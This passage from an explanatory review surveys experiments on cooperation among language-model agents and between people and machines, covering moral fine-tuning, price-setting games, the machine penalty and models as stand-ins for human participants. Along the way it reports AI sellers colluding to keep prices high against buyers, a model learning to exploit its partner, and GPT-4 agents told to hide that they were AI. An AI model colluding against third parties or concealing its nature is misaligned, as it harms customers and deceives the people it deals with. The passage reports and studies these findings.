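where p is the probability it assigns to the other player cooperating first. The left side is the expected gain from defecting. The right side is what a pair would lose if everyone defected on cooperators. Using the beliefs that the moral copy itself reported, four of the test games come out as follows:

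| Payoffs (T, R, P, S) | Expected gain | Pair's loss | Formula | Moral copy cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 45, 15, 10 | 25.7 | −10 | Defect | 32% |
| 90, 55, 20, 10 | 31.5 | 10 | Defect | 100% |
| 90, 65, 25, 10 | 22.5 | 30 | Cooperate | 100% |
| 80, 65, 25, 20 | 13.5 | 30 | Cooperate | 100% |

The moral copy responded to the first case but not the second. In the first game, when a check left out the statement of the agent's identity and goals, it always defected when moving first or facing a cooperator, and always cooperated with a defector. This strange pattern follows from the formula. One player exploiting the other earns the pair 100 points in that game, while mutual cooperation earns 90, so a player who is equally likely to be on either side does best on average if everyone plays this way. A model that had only learned to be nice would be unlikely to play this way. The moral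 copy seems to have learned a rough version of the calculation, which works when the payoffs are lopsided enough.

The selfish copy cooperated in every game when it moved first, even when, by its own stated beliefs, defecting was worth 50 points and cooperating 27.5. Lu and colleagues suspect that their selection of training examples caused this, since cooperating first was often the right answer in the training set.

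### Trust, ultimatums and self-driving cars

Neither copy had seen the trust game during training. Under the formula, the moral copy should have kept the money in the two cases where returning it left the pair no better off. In the check without the identity statement, it returned the money 0% of the time in one of these cases and 16% in the other, but 100% of the time in the four cases where returning it increased the pair's total. This is the best sign that something more general than the training game carried over, although under the formula it should have kept the money in one of those four cases too. With the identity statement, the results fit the formula less well, and the moral copy returned the money 30% and 100% of the time in the first two cases. The selfish copy should never have returned anything, but it did so 55% of the time, and more often when keeping the money paid 90 points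 than when it paid 80.

The results were worse in the ultimatum game. A responder got between 15 and 40 points by accepting an unequal offer and 10 by refusing, so accepting was the better choice under both formulas. When the offer was 15, the selfish copy refused every time and the moral copy accepted 2% of the time. People accepted 81% of the time. GPT-4o had accepted 54% of the time before fine-tuning, so training moved both copies away from their intended behavior on this decision.

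Labels may explain part of this. The training examples always call the cooperative first move LEFT, and the printed prompts appear to use LEFT for the friendly first move in the trust and ultimatum games too. The selfish copy chose LEFT every time in all three games. The researchers did not report a test with the labels swapped, so at least that copy may just have had a habit of answering LEFT.

Lu and colleagues also tried dilemmas about self-driving cars from a 2016 study by Jean-François Bonnefon and others, which they call the Moral Machine. The first question was whether a car should swerve and kill its passenger to save ten pedestrians. Both copies answered yes every time, but so did GPT-4o. The second question was how willing the agent would be, from 0 to 100, to buy a car that sacrifices its passengers to save more lives.

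| Passengers: the agent and... | People | GPT-4o | Selfish copy | Moral copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A family member | 27 | 66 | 20 | 66 |
| A coworker | 37 | 71 | 88 | 67 |

The researchers take the moral copy's steady answers as a sign of Kantian consistency, but those answers are also very close to GPT-4o's. The selfish copy's answers did change with the passenger. A self-interested buyer would want the alternative, a car that protects its passengers, but the selfish copy's willingness to buy it was 0 with a family member aboard and about 1 with a coworker. The selfish copy's average of 20 is also misleading, because its answers varied as much as that average allows, so it must have answered 100 in a fifth of the sessions and 0 in the rest.

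### When the cooperators are sellers

In the last test, two copies of a model set prices for competing products that each cost $1 to make. If each seller chooses the best price given the other's, both charge $1.47. A monopolist owning both products would charge $1.93. As in CoopEval's traveller's dilemma, the sellers cooperate by keeping prices high.

The sellers' customers are not players in this game. With the study's demand formula and 100 potential customers, moving from the competitive price to the monopoly price raises the sellers' joint profit from 44.6 to 67.5 and cuts the number of buyers from about 94 to 73. By the standard measure for this kind of demand, buyers' gains from trading drop from about 72 to 33, so buyers lose considerably more than the sellers gain.

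The models played three runs of 300 rounds under each of two prompts. One stressed long-run profit, and the other added that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. These are the average prices over the last 20 rounds:

| Two identical sellers | Profit prompt | Competitive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $1.84 | $1.53 |
| Selfish copies | $1.73 | $1.48 |
| Moral copies | $1.64 | $1.44 |

GPT-4o, the most cooperative of the three in the earlier games, was the worst for buyers. The moral copies charged the least. Their prices were below the competitive level, which Lu and colleagues describe as consistent with a Kantian preference.

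The moral copies' formula implies higher prices than they charged. A seller who asks "what would I earn if we both charged this?" arrives at the monopoly price. With k = 0.5, two sellers following the formula would settle at about $1.71, roughly halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. The moral copies' low prices benefit buyers, but the formula did not produce them. Perhaps the training strengthened an association between acting morally and charging a fair price, but three runs per condition are too few to tell.

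*Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (Centre for Human Progress, 2026) describes a research project on agents that act for different people and lists this kind of collusion among its main risks. Training agents to cooperate better with each other would not prevent it and could make it worse, so the designer has to decide whose payoffs count.

### Rewards for moral play

A designer can also teach morals through the reward in reinforcement learning instead of through worked answers. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) did this in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* with Gemma 2, the same 2-billion-weight Google model that learned to exploit its partner in the opponent-shaping experiment. The model played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0.

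One reward followed deontological ethics, which judges an act by whether it breaks a duty. It penalised the model for defecting on a partner who had cooperated in the previous round. The other followed utilitarian ethics, which judges an act by its consequences, and gave the model the sum of both players' points. That sum is 6 for mutual cooperation, 4 if only one player cooperates and 2 for mutual defection. Cooperating therefore adds 2 points whatever the partner does, just as it would for a small network that puts full weight on its partner's reward. The deontological reward penalises betraying a cooperator but not retaliating against a defector, so an agent that follows it need not be exploitable.

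The researchers also trained a model to play selfishly, then switched to a moral reward, and the model partly unlearned its selfish strategy. This matters because a developer may want to correct a model that already has bad habits, and Piche and colleagues had found that training a model on its own points reliably produces such habits.

Some of the moral behaviour carried over to four other two-player games, but the utilitarian model kept cooperating even where this lowered the joint payoff, whereas an agent maximising the total would have defected. Swapping the labels of the two actions also changed its behaviour. Both results suggest that the model had learned a pattern, which is unsurprising given its training. In a prisoner's dilemma with fixed payoffs, "maximise the total" and "choose the cooperative action" always lead to the same choice, so the reward cannot teach the difference. Lu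 and colleagues did vary the payoffs, which may be why their moral copy sometimes defected when it should have. Varying the labels as well would be an easy improvement.

Larger models also have such problems. Centre for Human Progress cites a 2026 result in which four frontier models changed between 0% and 22% of their moral judgments when the same considerations came in a different order. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) notes that models' verdicts on moral dilemmas are typically inconsistent even when researchers repeat the same question, and it proposes measuring whether an agent has a coherent policy at all. There is little point in asking which moral aim an agent has if its answers depend on order or chance.

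A fair test must also leave out the instructions used in training. *MoralReason* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to teach models a chosen moral framework, then tests them on unseen scenarios with only the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." Any moral preference the models show under that prompt must come from their weights.

### Algorithms that copy dictators

A designer can train an algorithm on people's behavior instead of writing down a moral rule. Those people may behave differently because they know they are teaching it. *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) tested this in an online experiment with real money.

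Participants first earned 1,200 points each by searching for number sequences, so that they would feel they owned the points. The researchers then paired them, and one member of each pair, the dictator, made 30 choices between two ways of dividing points. In each choice, one option gave the dictator at least as much as the other. The researchers used these choices to train a random forest, an algorithm that combines the votes of many simple decision trees, to predict what the dictator would choose in a 31st decision. That prediction determined real payments to both players.

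All the dictators knew this. The researchers varied what else depended on the algorithm:

- In the baseline, it decided only for the current pair.
- In a second condition, the dictator's choices also provided training data for a future pair.
- In a third, the current players later received extra money that depended on the future pair's earnings.
- In two "switch" conditions, there was a 50% chance that the dictator and the recipient would swap payoffs. In one, this applied to the algorithm's decision for the current pair. In the other, it applied to the extra money from the future pair.

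Dictators became less selfish only when they might end up with the recipient's share themselves. Knowing that their choices would affect strangers did not make them more generous, and neither did a financial stake in the future pair's earnings, as long as they stayed in the better position. In the condition with both a future pair and a possible swap, they chose the selfish option less often and the fairer one more often, even at a cost to themselves. An earlier version of the paper, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2021), reports that adding the future pair reduced selfish choices further once a swap was possible. Concern for the future pair may therefore have played some part, but only when dictators also faced a possible swap.

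The possibility of a swap makes a dictator consider both positions, much as the moral term in *homo moralis* does. Klockmann and colleagues compare it to the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose rules without knowing their own place in society. They found the change too large to explain by dictators maximising their expected earnings. Dislike of risk could still explain some of it, because a possible swap turns an unequal split into a gamble but doesn't affect an equal one.

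The experiment shows that telling people about the consequences for others is a weak way to get better training data. It doesn't test whether training an algorithm in itself changes people's generosity, because even the baseline dictators were training one.

The random forest has no aim of its own and only extends regularities in 30 choices to a similar one, so its decisions will be about as selfish as those of the person who trained it. Klockmann and colleagues conclude that designers should give machines explicit ethical rules instead of averaging human decisions, since most people are not ideal models of ethical behaviour. But explicit rules can also have gaps, and two sellers who followed the explicit formula for *homo moralis* would still overcharge their customers.

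## People playing with machines

Most of the agents described so far have played against other agents. When people join the game, the result also depends on how they treat a partner they know is a machine. They usually cooperate less with it than with another person, a gap researchers call the machine penalty. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, note that drivers are also more likely to deny the right of way to a self-driving car than to another driver.

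### Distrust or exploitation

A person might defect on a machine because they expect it to defect too, or because they expect it to cooperate and want to take advantage of that. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns more in both cases, so the choice alone does not reveal the reason. Jurgis Karpus and colleagues argue for the second explanation in a 2021 paper whose title describes humans as "keen to exploit benevolent AI".

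Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues at Universitat Jaume I in Castellón, Spain, compared what participants did with what they expected their partner to do (*Exploiting the machine*, 2025). The partner was either another person or an artificial agent playing on a person's behalf. In one-shot games, participants were as likely to cooperate with the agent as with a person. In repeated games of fixed length, they were less likely to cooperate with the agent. They were also more likely to exploit it by defecting when they expected it to cooperate, which distrust cannot explain.

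The one-shot result suggests that participants still cared about a partner represented by a machine, since a selfish player has no reason to cooperate in a single round. In repeated play, where the players have an ongoing relationship, people may feel less obliged to return a machine's favours or worry less that it will retaliate, but the experiment does not establish which.

### Who receives the machine's earnings

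In many experiments, it is unclear whether defecting on a machine harms anyone. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development discusses this problem in a research summary called *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, which shares its title with the earlier work on outside planners. More than 160 behavioural studies have examined cooperation between people and machines, and they differ in how they handle the machine's earnings. In some, a person called a "token player" receives them. In others, researchers tell participants that nobody receives the money, or don't mention it.

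The institute's researchers compared these arrangements in an online experiment with real payments. In the dictator game, having a token player almost doubled people's willingness to share with a machine compared with giving them no information. Participants who received no information tended to assume whatever suited them and shared little.

If nobody receives the machine's points, that alone could produce a machine penalty, even among people with no prejudice against machines. Take a person who gives a human partner's points 0.8 times the weight of their own, in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. With a cooperative human partner, cooperating is worth 3 + 0.8 × 3 = 5.4 to this person and defecting is worth 5, so they cooperate. With a cooperative machine whose points go to nobody, cooperating is worth only 3 and defecting is still worth 5, so they defect.

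However, the fact that machines are not paid cannot fully explain why people exploit them. The artificial agent in Castellón played on behalf of a person, and participants still exploited it more than they exploited human partners.

### Fair agents and altruistic agents

If people exploit machines that always cooperate, a less accommodating machine might do better. Wang and colleagues tested this with 1,152 students at five Chinese universities, who played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a new partner each time. Before each decision, the two players sent each other two short messages. Half the students knew whether their partners were humans or "intelligent machines", while the other half knew only that their partners could be either. Each half was divided among four kinds of partner, making eight groups of 144 students.

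Each player earned 70 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 80 and the cooperator got 10. Defecting on a cooperator therefore gained a player only 10 points, worth 0.60 yuan, while the partner lost 60. A player who valued the partner's points at more than a sixth of their own would cooperate if sure that the partner would too. The larger risk was that the partner would defect, because a player who cooperated would then get 30 points less than by defecting.

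OpenAI's GPT-4 played the machines. All agents received the same rules and the same instructions to reason step by step, along with one of three personalities:

- The cooperative agent tried to maximise both players' payoffs and cared about its partner's feelings.
- The selfish agent cared only about its own payoff.
- The fair agent tried to maximise its own payoff but also valued fairness and its partner's interests, though less than its own.

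The researchers did not tell any agent to cooperate, defect, or keep or break promises. They did tell every agent to sound human and not to reveal that it was an AI, although the informed students already knew. The prompts appear in an earlier preprint of the study, *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024).

The table compares informed students who played with machines to those who played with humans. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen student with human partners cooperated more often than a randomly chosen student with machine partners, counting ties as half. It is calculated from the reported test statistics, and would be 50% if it made no difference whether partners were human or machine.

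| Machine partner | How the machine played | Drop in students' cooperation, in standard deviations | Chance that the student with human partners cooperated more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Mostly cooperated | 0.11 | 54% |
| Cooperative | Almost always cooperated | 0.52 | 65% |
| Selfish | Mostly defected | 0.97 | 73% |

The drop with fair agents was not statistically significant. With groups of this size, the data fit anything from a slight increase to a drop of about a third of a standard deviation. Fair agents clearly did better than cooperative ones, but a small machine penalty may have remained. The main results were the same among students who did not know what kind of partner they had.

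The cooperative agents always kept their promises, and students rated them as more trustworthy, likable and fair than human partners. Cooperating with them was also the safest choice in the experiment, since students could lose at most 10 points a round by doing so. Surprisingly, students still cooperated with them less than with other people, so distrust, dislike and fear of losing points are all poor explanations.

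In their messages, students agreed to cooperate with fair agents more often than with human partners, but they also broke those agreements more often. These two differences roughly cancelled out, so students cooperated with fair agents about as often as with humans overall.

### Why fairness might work

Wang and colleagues base their explanation on what people believe others do. After the game, each student guessed how often the other students in the same condition had cooperated, and earned a bonus of 10 yuan for a correct guess. Students who had played with fair agents guessed higher than any other group, including those who had played with humans. Students with selfish partners mostly expected defection. Among students with cooperative partners, some expected others to reciprocate the machine's cooperation and some expected them to exploit it. A student's own cooperation correlated more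 strongly with these guesses than with any rating of the partner.

On this account, a fair agent resembles a conditional cooperator. People are used to such partners, so cooperating with one seems normal. Wang and colleagues suggest that because unconditional kindness does not fit this pattern, some people see it as an opportunity to exploit the agent.

They support this with a curve relating a student's cooperation to how often the agents broke promises. Cooperation first rises as broken promises become more common, peaks when agents break about 18% of their promises, by the reported coefficients, and then falls steeply. This does not mean that breaking a few promises makes a machine more persuasive, because the rising part of the curve largely compares the cooperative agents, which kept all their promises, with the fair agents, which broke some. The two personalities also differed in their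 messages and their other choices.

The guesses have a similar weakness, because students made them after playing, and those who had cooperated may have assumed that others did the same. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. A stronger test would keep the messages the same and vary only how the agent responds to a defection.

Payment could matter here too, since the article describes payments only to the students. If the machines' points went to nobody, defecting against them harmed no one, and the penalty for cooperative agents might have been smaller with a token player. But the same applied to the fair agents, so it does not explain why they did better than the cooperative ones.

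The result may also depend on the model and the participants. In the preprint's simulations, where agents played only each other, fair agents running on GPT-4 generally cooperated more and broke fewer promises than fair agents given the same prompt but running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The students were about 20 years old on average and all lived in China, and the penalty varies between countries. Participants in the United States have cooperated less with artificial agents than with humans, while participants in Japan have cooperated equally with both.

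Cooperation was also high with a newer model in a game where the same partners met repeatedly. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 126 people played an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma with GPT-5.2 and could chat with it either before every round or only before the first round of each match. However, the human pairs used for comparison came from an earlier experiment, and players may cooperate in a repeated game out of self-interest.

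### When a machine decides for another person

People increasingly meet machines that act for someone else. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*. They had 2,905 people play games in pairs, and ChatGPT could decide for one player in each pair. That player still received the money, so exploiting ChatGPT meant taking money from a human. Another 647 people judged whether decisions came from a human or an AI.

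In some conditions, chance determined whether ChatGPT made a player's decision, while in others the player could choose to hand it over. When the AI's involvement was visible, the partner stated two choices, one in case the human decided and one in case ChatGPT did.

| Partner's choice | If the human decides | If ChatGPT decides |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
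| Trusts the other player in the trust game | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperates in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Picks the most common option in a coordination game | 69% | 60% |

Offers in the ultimatum game also fell by about 6% when ChatGPT would decide whether to accept them. All of these differences were statistically significant, but most people made the same kind of choice either way. Stating both choices side by side may have encouraged participants to treat the two cases differently.

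Both distrust and weaker concern for the other player seem to have contributed. Participants rated ChatGPT as less trustworthy and cooperative than humans, and said they cared less about equality when it made the decisions. Some players personalised ChatGPT by answering seven questions about themselves, such as whether they preferred selfishness or altruism, and it then decided as a person with those answers would. Their partners knew this but treated the AI no better.

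The drop disappeared when partners could not tell whether a human or the AI was deciding. They behaved much as they did towards humans, even though they expected others to use the AI. Players handed over 41% of decisions in this case, and 38% when the AI's involvement was visible. So people have a small incentive to hide their use of AI. The raters could distinguish human from AI decisions only when they also saw written justifications.

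The same conflict between honesty and cooperation had appeared with simpler programs. In 2019, Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found that bots got more cooperation from people than other humans did in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but lost that advantage when participants knew they were playing a bot. Concealing that a player is a bot preserves cooperation by withholding information that would change people's choices.

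### When others may ask an AI for advice

An AI can also affect people who neither use it nor play against it. *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI* (Atella-Suri and Kube, 2026) tested this with 241 people at the University of Bonn. Groups of four played the Zurich public goods game once, with 20 tokens each. The main comparison was between two sets of participants who could not use AI. One set knew that nobody in their group could use it, while the other knew that some members might.

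Participants in groups without AI contributed 9.53 tokens on average, while those whose group members might use it contributed 7.39, or 22% less. The paper reports 29% because it divides the difference by the lower contribution. The result was only just significant on a one-sided test, so it needs replication.

The mix of participant types hardly changed. By the paper's classification, 73% were conditional cooperators without AI in the group and 80% with it, while free riders made up 12% and 13%. But conditional cooperators raised their contributions less in response to others who might use AI. Participants also felt less close to their group and thought that others considered a smaller contribution appropriate, 6.6 tokens instead of 8.6. But they expected others to contribute only slightly less, 7.3 tokens instead of 7.8. A weaker sense of what the group considered right therefore fits the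 result better than an expectation of widespread free riding.

Atella-Suri and Kube expected the opposite effect in a second game, where each player divided 20 hours between a private and a group project. A player who put g hours into the group project received

payment = 20 − g + 1.6 × (smallest contribution in the group).

If all four players put in 20 hours, each gets 32. If one puts in only 10, the other three get 16 each for their 20 hours. Average effort fell from 12.6 hours to 10.4 when others might use AI. AI advice could have had the opposite effect by making everyone more confident about aiming high, because a selfish player does best by matching the lowest contributor.

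Uncertainty about the advice may have been a factor. When Atella-Suri and Kube asked models how much to contribute to the public good, ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended contributing nothing in 95 of 100 trials. Gemini 3 Fast recommended contributing nothing in 43 trials and the full 20 tokens in 54. A participant could reasonably expect selfish advice from one model and generous advice from the other.

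These results are hard to reconcile with those of Dvorak and colleagues, who found no drop when AI use was possible but hidden. The Bonn instructions forbade participants to use a tool that others might be allowed to use, and participants may have resented this or felt like outsiders. A comparison group whose members might consult a human expert would show whether AI itself matters. Atella-Suri and Kube report that a 2025 study by Shen and colleagues also found no significant change in overall cooperation when one player had AI assistance, although players without it saw assisted partners as more competitive and less warm.

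### Models as judges of generosity

People also ask language models whether someone behaved well. Such judgments could affect cooperation because people tend to help those with a good reputation. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2026) measured how 21 models judge people who help or refuse to help others, then simulated what would happen if people adopted those judgments.

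The measurements used 43,200 short descriptions in which a donor could help a recipient at a cost. Each description gave the recipient's reputation and stated whether the donor had helped, and the model had to label the donor good or bad. All the models except Llama 2 7B generally labeled donors good for helping a good person and bad for refusing to help one. Their labels differed when the recipient had a bad reputation.

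Theorists describe four consistent ways to judge that case. All four give the same judgments about good recipients. The last column, from the simulation, gives the approximate share of decisions in which people cooperated.

| Norm | Helping a bad person is | Refusing a bad person is | Simulated cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | bad | good | 96% |
| Simple standing | good | good | 75% |
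| Image scoring | good | bad | 51% |
| Shunning | bad | bad | 24% |

Under image scoring, people who punish a known free rider by refusing to help lose their own good reputation, whereas stern judging and simple standing let them keep it. Shunning is worse than image scoring because anyone who meets a person with a bad reputation gets one too, whatever they do, so bad reputations spread.

Most of the models fell between image scoring and simple standing, and newer, larger versions tended towards simple standing. Llama 3.3 70B was close to stern judging. The verdicts also varied with the context and with names that suggested a person's gender or cultural background, and some models were much less consistent than others. Extra instructions in the prompt partly changed the norms of some models.

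The cooperation figures come from a simulation, not from human participants. Its 100 members all follow the same model's judgments and share the same opinion of each person, and receiving help is worth five times what the helper gives up. Changing the assumption of shared opinions can reverse the ranking. When opinions are private, Llama 3.3 70B's norm leads to almost no cooperation, because someone who rightly refuses to help a person they consider bad looks bad to everyone who considers that person good. Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm, which is close to image scoring, leads to only moderate cooperation but holds up better under private opinions. The simulation therefore shows that small differences in judgment could matter a great deal, but it can't predict how the models will affect real communities.

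### Machines inside human groups

Experiments with real groups have found that bots can both help and harm them. Atella-Suri and Kube describe a 2017 experiment by Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis, in which people in a network had to coordinate their choices. A few bots in central positions improved the whole group's coordination when they behaved somewhat randomly. A group can get stuck in a poor arrangement even when each person responds sensibly to their neighbours, and a bot's occasional random move can give its neighbours a reason to try something else.

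The bots in that experiment helped people solve a coordination problem, where everyone gains from success, so the experiment does not show that the bots would make anyone more generous. A skilled machine is also not always a good teammate. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues reported in 2025 that adding automated co-workers could worsen a team's performance even when the machine was better at the task than the human workers. The teams had more coordination failures, and people trusted each other less and put in less effort.

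## How far the models match human generosity

A language model that gives away $28 of $100 matches the human average in the dictator game, but it may not give the way people do. In an invented population of 100 players who each divide $100, suppose 30 give nothing, 30 give $20, 36 give $50 and 4 give everything. A second population consists of 100 copies of a program that answers "28" to every question. Both populations give $28 on average, but they might respond very differently when an experimenter changes the game.

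| Average gift (invented figures) | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard game | $28 | $28 |
| The recipient gets only 25 cents of each dollar given | $15 | $28 |
| Players have seen that most others gave nothing | $18 | $28 |
| Players can also take up to $20 from the recipient | $6 | $28 |
| The question is how much to keep, not how much to give | $28 | $72 |

A model that gives as people do should therefore match more than their average gift. Its gifts should vary as much as people's do, and it should respond similarly to costs and to what other players do. In a repeated public goods game, its contributions should decline about as fast as people's do. Changes in wording, an option to take money and a different cultural background should affect it about as much as they affect people. Even a model that passed these tests might give for different reasons.

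### Averages and individual differences

Schmidt, Bonati and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-3.5 altruistic advice is sensitive to reciprocal concerns*, asked GPT-3.5 to advise players on how much of 10 euros to hand over. In the ultimatum game, where the recipient can refuse the offer, it suggested 4.13 euros on average, close to the 40% people offer. In the dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse, it suggested 6.44 euros, more than twice what people give. People give less when the recipient cannot refuse, but GPT-3.5 advised them to give more, so testing only the ultimatum game would have made its advice look more human than it was.

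GPT-3.5's advice also varied less than people's choices do. Its standard deviation in the dictator game was about 16% of the sum. For people, it must be at least 25%, given how many of Engel's dictators gave nothing, half or everything. Some of the human spread comes from pooling different experiments, but the GPT-3.5 data also combine different settings, including the age and gender of the person asking. Models that nearly always give either nothing or half have a different problem, since they don't reproduce the other amounts people choose.

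Even if a model's choices are spread out like people's, the match could be misleading. A model's answers to the same prompt vary because it picks its words partly at random, while people's choices vary because they differ in income, upbringing and character. A researcher could test for this difference by having each simulated person play several games and checking whether their choices correlate across games as strongly as real people's do.

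### Costs, other players and time

*Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* reports an experiment in which average contributions to a public good changed by less than 1 percentage point when the marginal per-capita return rose from 0.4 to 0.8. The data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 5. One would expect people to contribute more at the higher return, because it cut their loss on each token from 0.6 to 0.2 and doubled what every other player received.

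A model that contributes the same amount at both returns is therefore consistent with how people behave. The trained models in *CoopShift*, which cooperated less as the benefits shrank, may be more sensitive to payoffs than people are in a single round. But people do seem to notice whether contributing helps the group at all. Conditional cooperators match others' contributions only when this makes the group better off, which it does at both returns.

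Some models respond to other players much as conditional cooperators do. In *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents*, Han, Battu and colleagues (2025) gave each of four models four partners. All the partners cooperated for five rounds, then one, two or three began to defect. Claude and GPT-4 mostly cooperated at first but almost stopped when three partners defected. GPT-3.5 and Mixtral cooperated only about half the time even when every partner cooperated.

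The models perhaps match people most closely in how their contributions decline over rounds. Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, pooled 237 published public goods games with 17,940 participants. Contributions began at an average of 49% of the endowment and fell by 2.4 percentage points a round. The language models in Hu and colleagues' experiment began at about 55% of their wealth and fell by about 3 points a round when no generous programs were present. However, those models carried their wealth from round to round, and similar declines can have different causes.

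### Wording and culture

People also respond to wording. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, cite an experiment in which people playing with computers contributed less when the instructions described contributions as donations rather than investments. A model whose answers depend on wording can therefore still match people, provided the same changes move its answers in the same direction and by a similar amount. The swing in GPT-4o's cooperation between two sets of instructions for the same game would be unusually large for a group of people.

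"Human" behaviour is harder to define because it varies between cultures. When Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran ultimatum games in 15 small-scale societies, the societies' average offers ranged from 26% to 58%, and in some societies responders refused offers of more than half. Han and colleagues note that language models have successfully replaced participants in some studies of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, but that this success does not extend to other cultures. A model that gives 28% everywhere would match a pooled average but misrepresent many of the societies included in it.

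### Models as stand-ins for people

If models behave enough like people, researchers could test experiments on them cheaply, or even use them instead of human participants. The best-known evidence that models do behave like people comes from Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues, who in 2024 compared ChatGPT's choices in a set of classic games with those of tens of thousands of people. They reported that GPT-4's behaviour was statistically indistinguishable from that of a randomly chosen person. Where it differed from typical human behaviour, it tended to be more altruistic and cooperative.

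It is much easier for a program to resemble one randomly chosen person than to reproduce how a whole population gives. Suppose a judge sees one gift from a person and one from a program, and picks whichever amount is more common among people as the human one. The judge would never pick the person over a program that always gives nothing, because giving nothing is the most common human choice.

Conversation tests have a similar weakness. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, when GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a persona, judges picked it as the human significantly more often than they picked real people. According to the paper, such a test measures how well a player fits the judges' expectations of people, which real people do not always fit.

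Han and colleagues tested whether models could reproduce a finding about how people cooperate in groups. In a 2014 experiment by David Rand and others, people in a ring played the prisoner's dilemma with their nearest neighbours, each making one choice that applied to all their neighbours. Cooperation was stable when the ratio of benefit to cost was greater than the number of neighbours. With two neighbours and a ratio of 6, for example, people cooperated more in a fixed ring than when the experimenters kept reshuffling the players.

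The researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play the same game with instructions to act like humans. GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time regardless of the ratio or the number of neighbours, and its cooperation rose and fell every two rounds, a pattern people do not show. GPT-4 cooperated more, but it cooperated most when partners were reshuffled, the reverse of the human pattern. Han and colleagues conclude that the models are "far from reproducing human behavior" and that more optimistic findings do not generalise.

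Han and colleagues' conclusion that the models do not adapt to their social surroundings is partly too strong. In their own data, Claude and GPT-4 stopped cooperating when their partners stopped, and GPT-4 cooperated more when the benefits were high and it had few neighbours. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers ran each version of the ring and reshuffled games only five times. Still, the network result is a good reason not to assume that a model that acts like people in a two-player game will also do so in a group.

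It is unclear whether post-training makes models less human-like. *CoopShift* found that it made models less cooperative in long games but more responsive to the payoffs, so the same training could make a model less like people on one test and more like them on another. *CoopShift* compared stages of training with each other, but we would need to compare them with people playing the same games to know which stage is most human-like.

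### People who cooperate with computers

In all of these tests, human behaviour is the standard for generosity. But Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Stuart West and their colleagues argue that many people contribute in public goods games because they misunderstand the payoffs, not because they are generous. They think these players contribute less as they learn.

In one of their experiments, players could put virtual money into a "black box" and saw how much came back after each round. They did not know that they were in a public goods game, that other people's money affected what they received, or that their own money helped anyone. According to Live Science, they still put in about as much as people who played the standard game.

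Burton-Chellew and West later varied how easily players could learn from their earnings. If r is the marginal per-capita return and n is the number of players, a player's influence over their own earnings is

influence = (1 − r) / ((1 − r) + r(n − 1)).

Here 1 − r is what a player loses by contributing their whole endowment, counted as 1, and r(n − 1) is the most they can gain from the others. With three players and a return of 0.4, influence is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.8), or 43%. With 12 players it is only 12%, because the other players' contributions can affect a player's payoff much more than their own does.

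In the black box, contributions fell from 46% to 15% over 16 rounds when players' influence was 43%. When their influence was 11% or 12%, contributions ended just above 50%, so the players had learned nothing on average. Contributions in the 237 published games also fell faster where players had more influence. In ten other games, the return was above 1, so contributing everything was best for both the player and the group. People still contributed only 66% at first, which a wish to help others cannot explain.

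Playing with computers is a more direct test. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) found that people fell into the same types, including conditional cooperators and free riders, when the other players were computers that could not benefit. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) repeated this on a larger scale, with 845 participants in Lausanne who each filled in the Zurich contribution table twice, once for a group of people and once for a group of computers that contributed at random.

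| | With people | With computers |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution | 34% | 30% |
| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
| Free riders | 10% | 17% |

Only 7% of participants were conditional cooperators with people and contributed nothing to computers. Subtracting contributions to computers from contributions to people suggests that only about 4% of the endowment depended on the other players being human. This estimate probably understates the effect of goodwill, because someone who contributes to computers out of confusion may also care about people but not contribute more when playing with them.

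Misunderstanding could also explain why contributions decline over rounds. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022) varied what 616 participants saw after each of nine rounds. Contributions fell from 49% to 18% when players saw only their own earnings, and from 47% to 29% when they saw only what the others had contributed. Showing earnings as well as contributions sped up the decline, although a player who understood the game could have calculated their earnings anyway. If disappointed conditional cooperators were the main cause, seeing others' contributions should have had a larger effect than seeing earnings.

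### The replies

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, repeated the comparison with computers after a stricter quiz, in which participants had to answer every question correctly before they could start the game. By the researchers' measure, only 2.5% to 4% of participants then misunderstood the game. The researchers conclude that contributions to people mainly reflect social preferences. They suggest that people contribute to computers because they follow social norms even where these serve no purpose.

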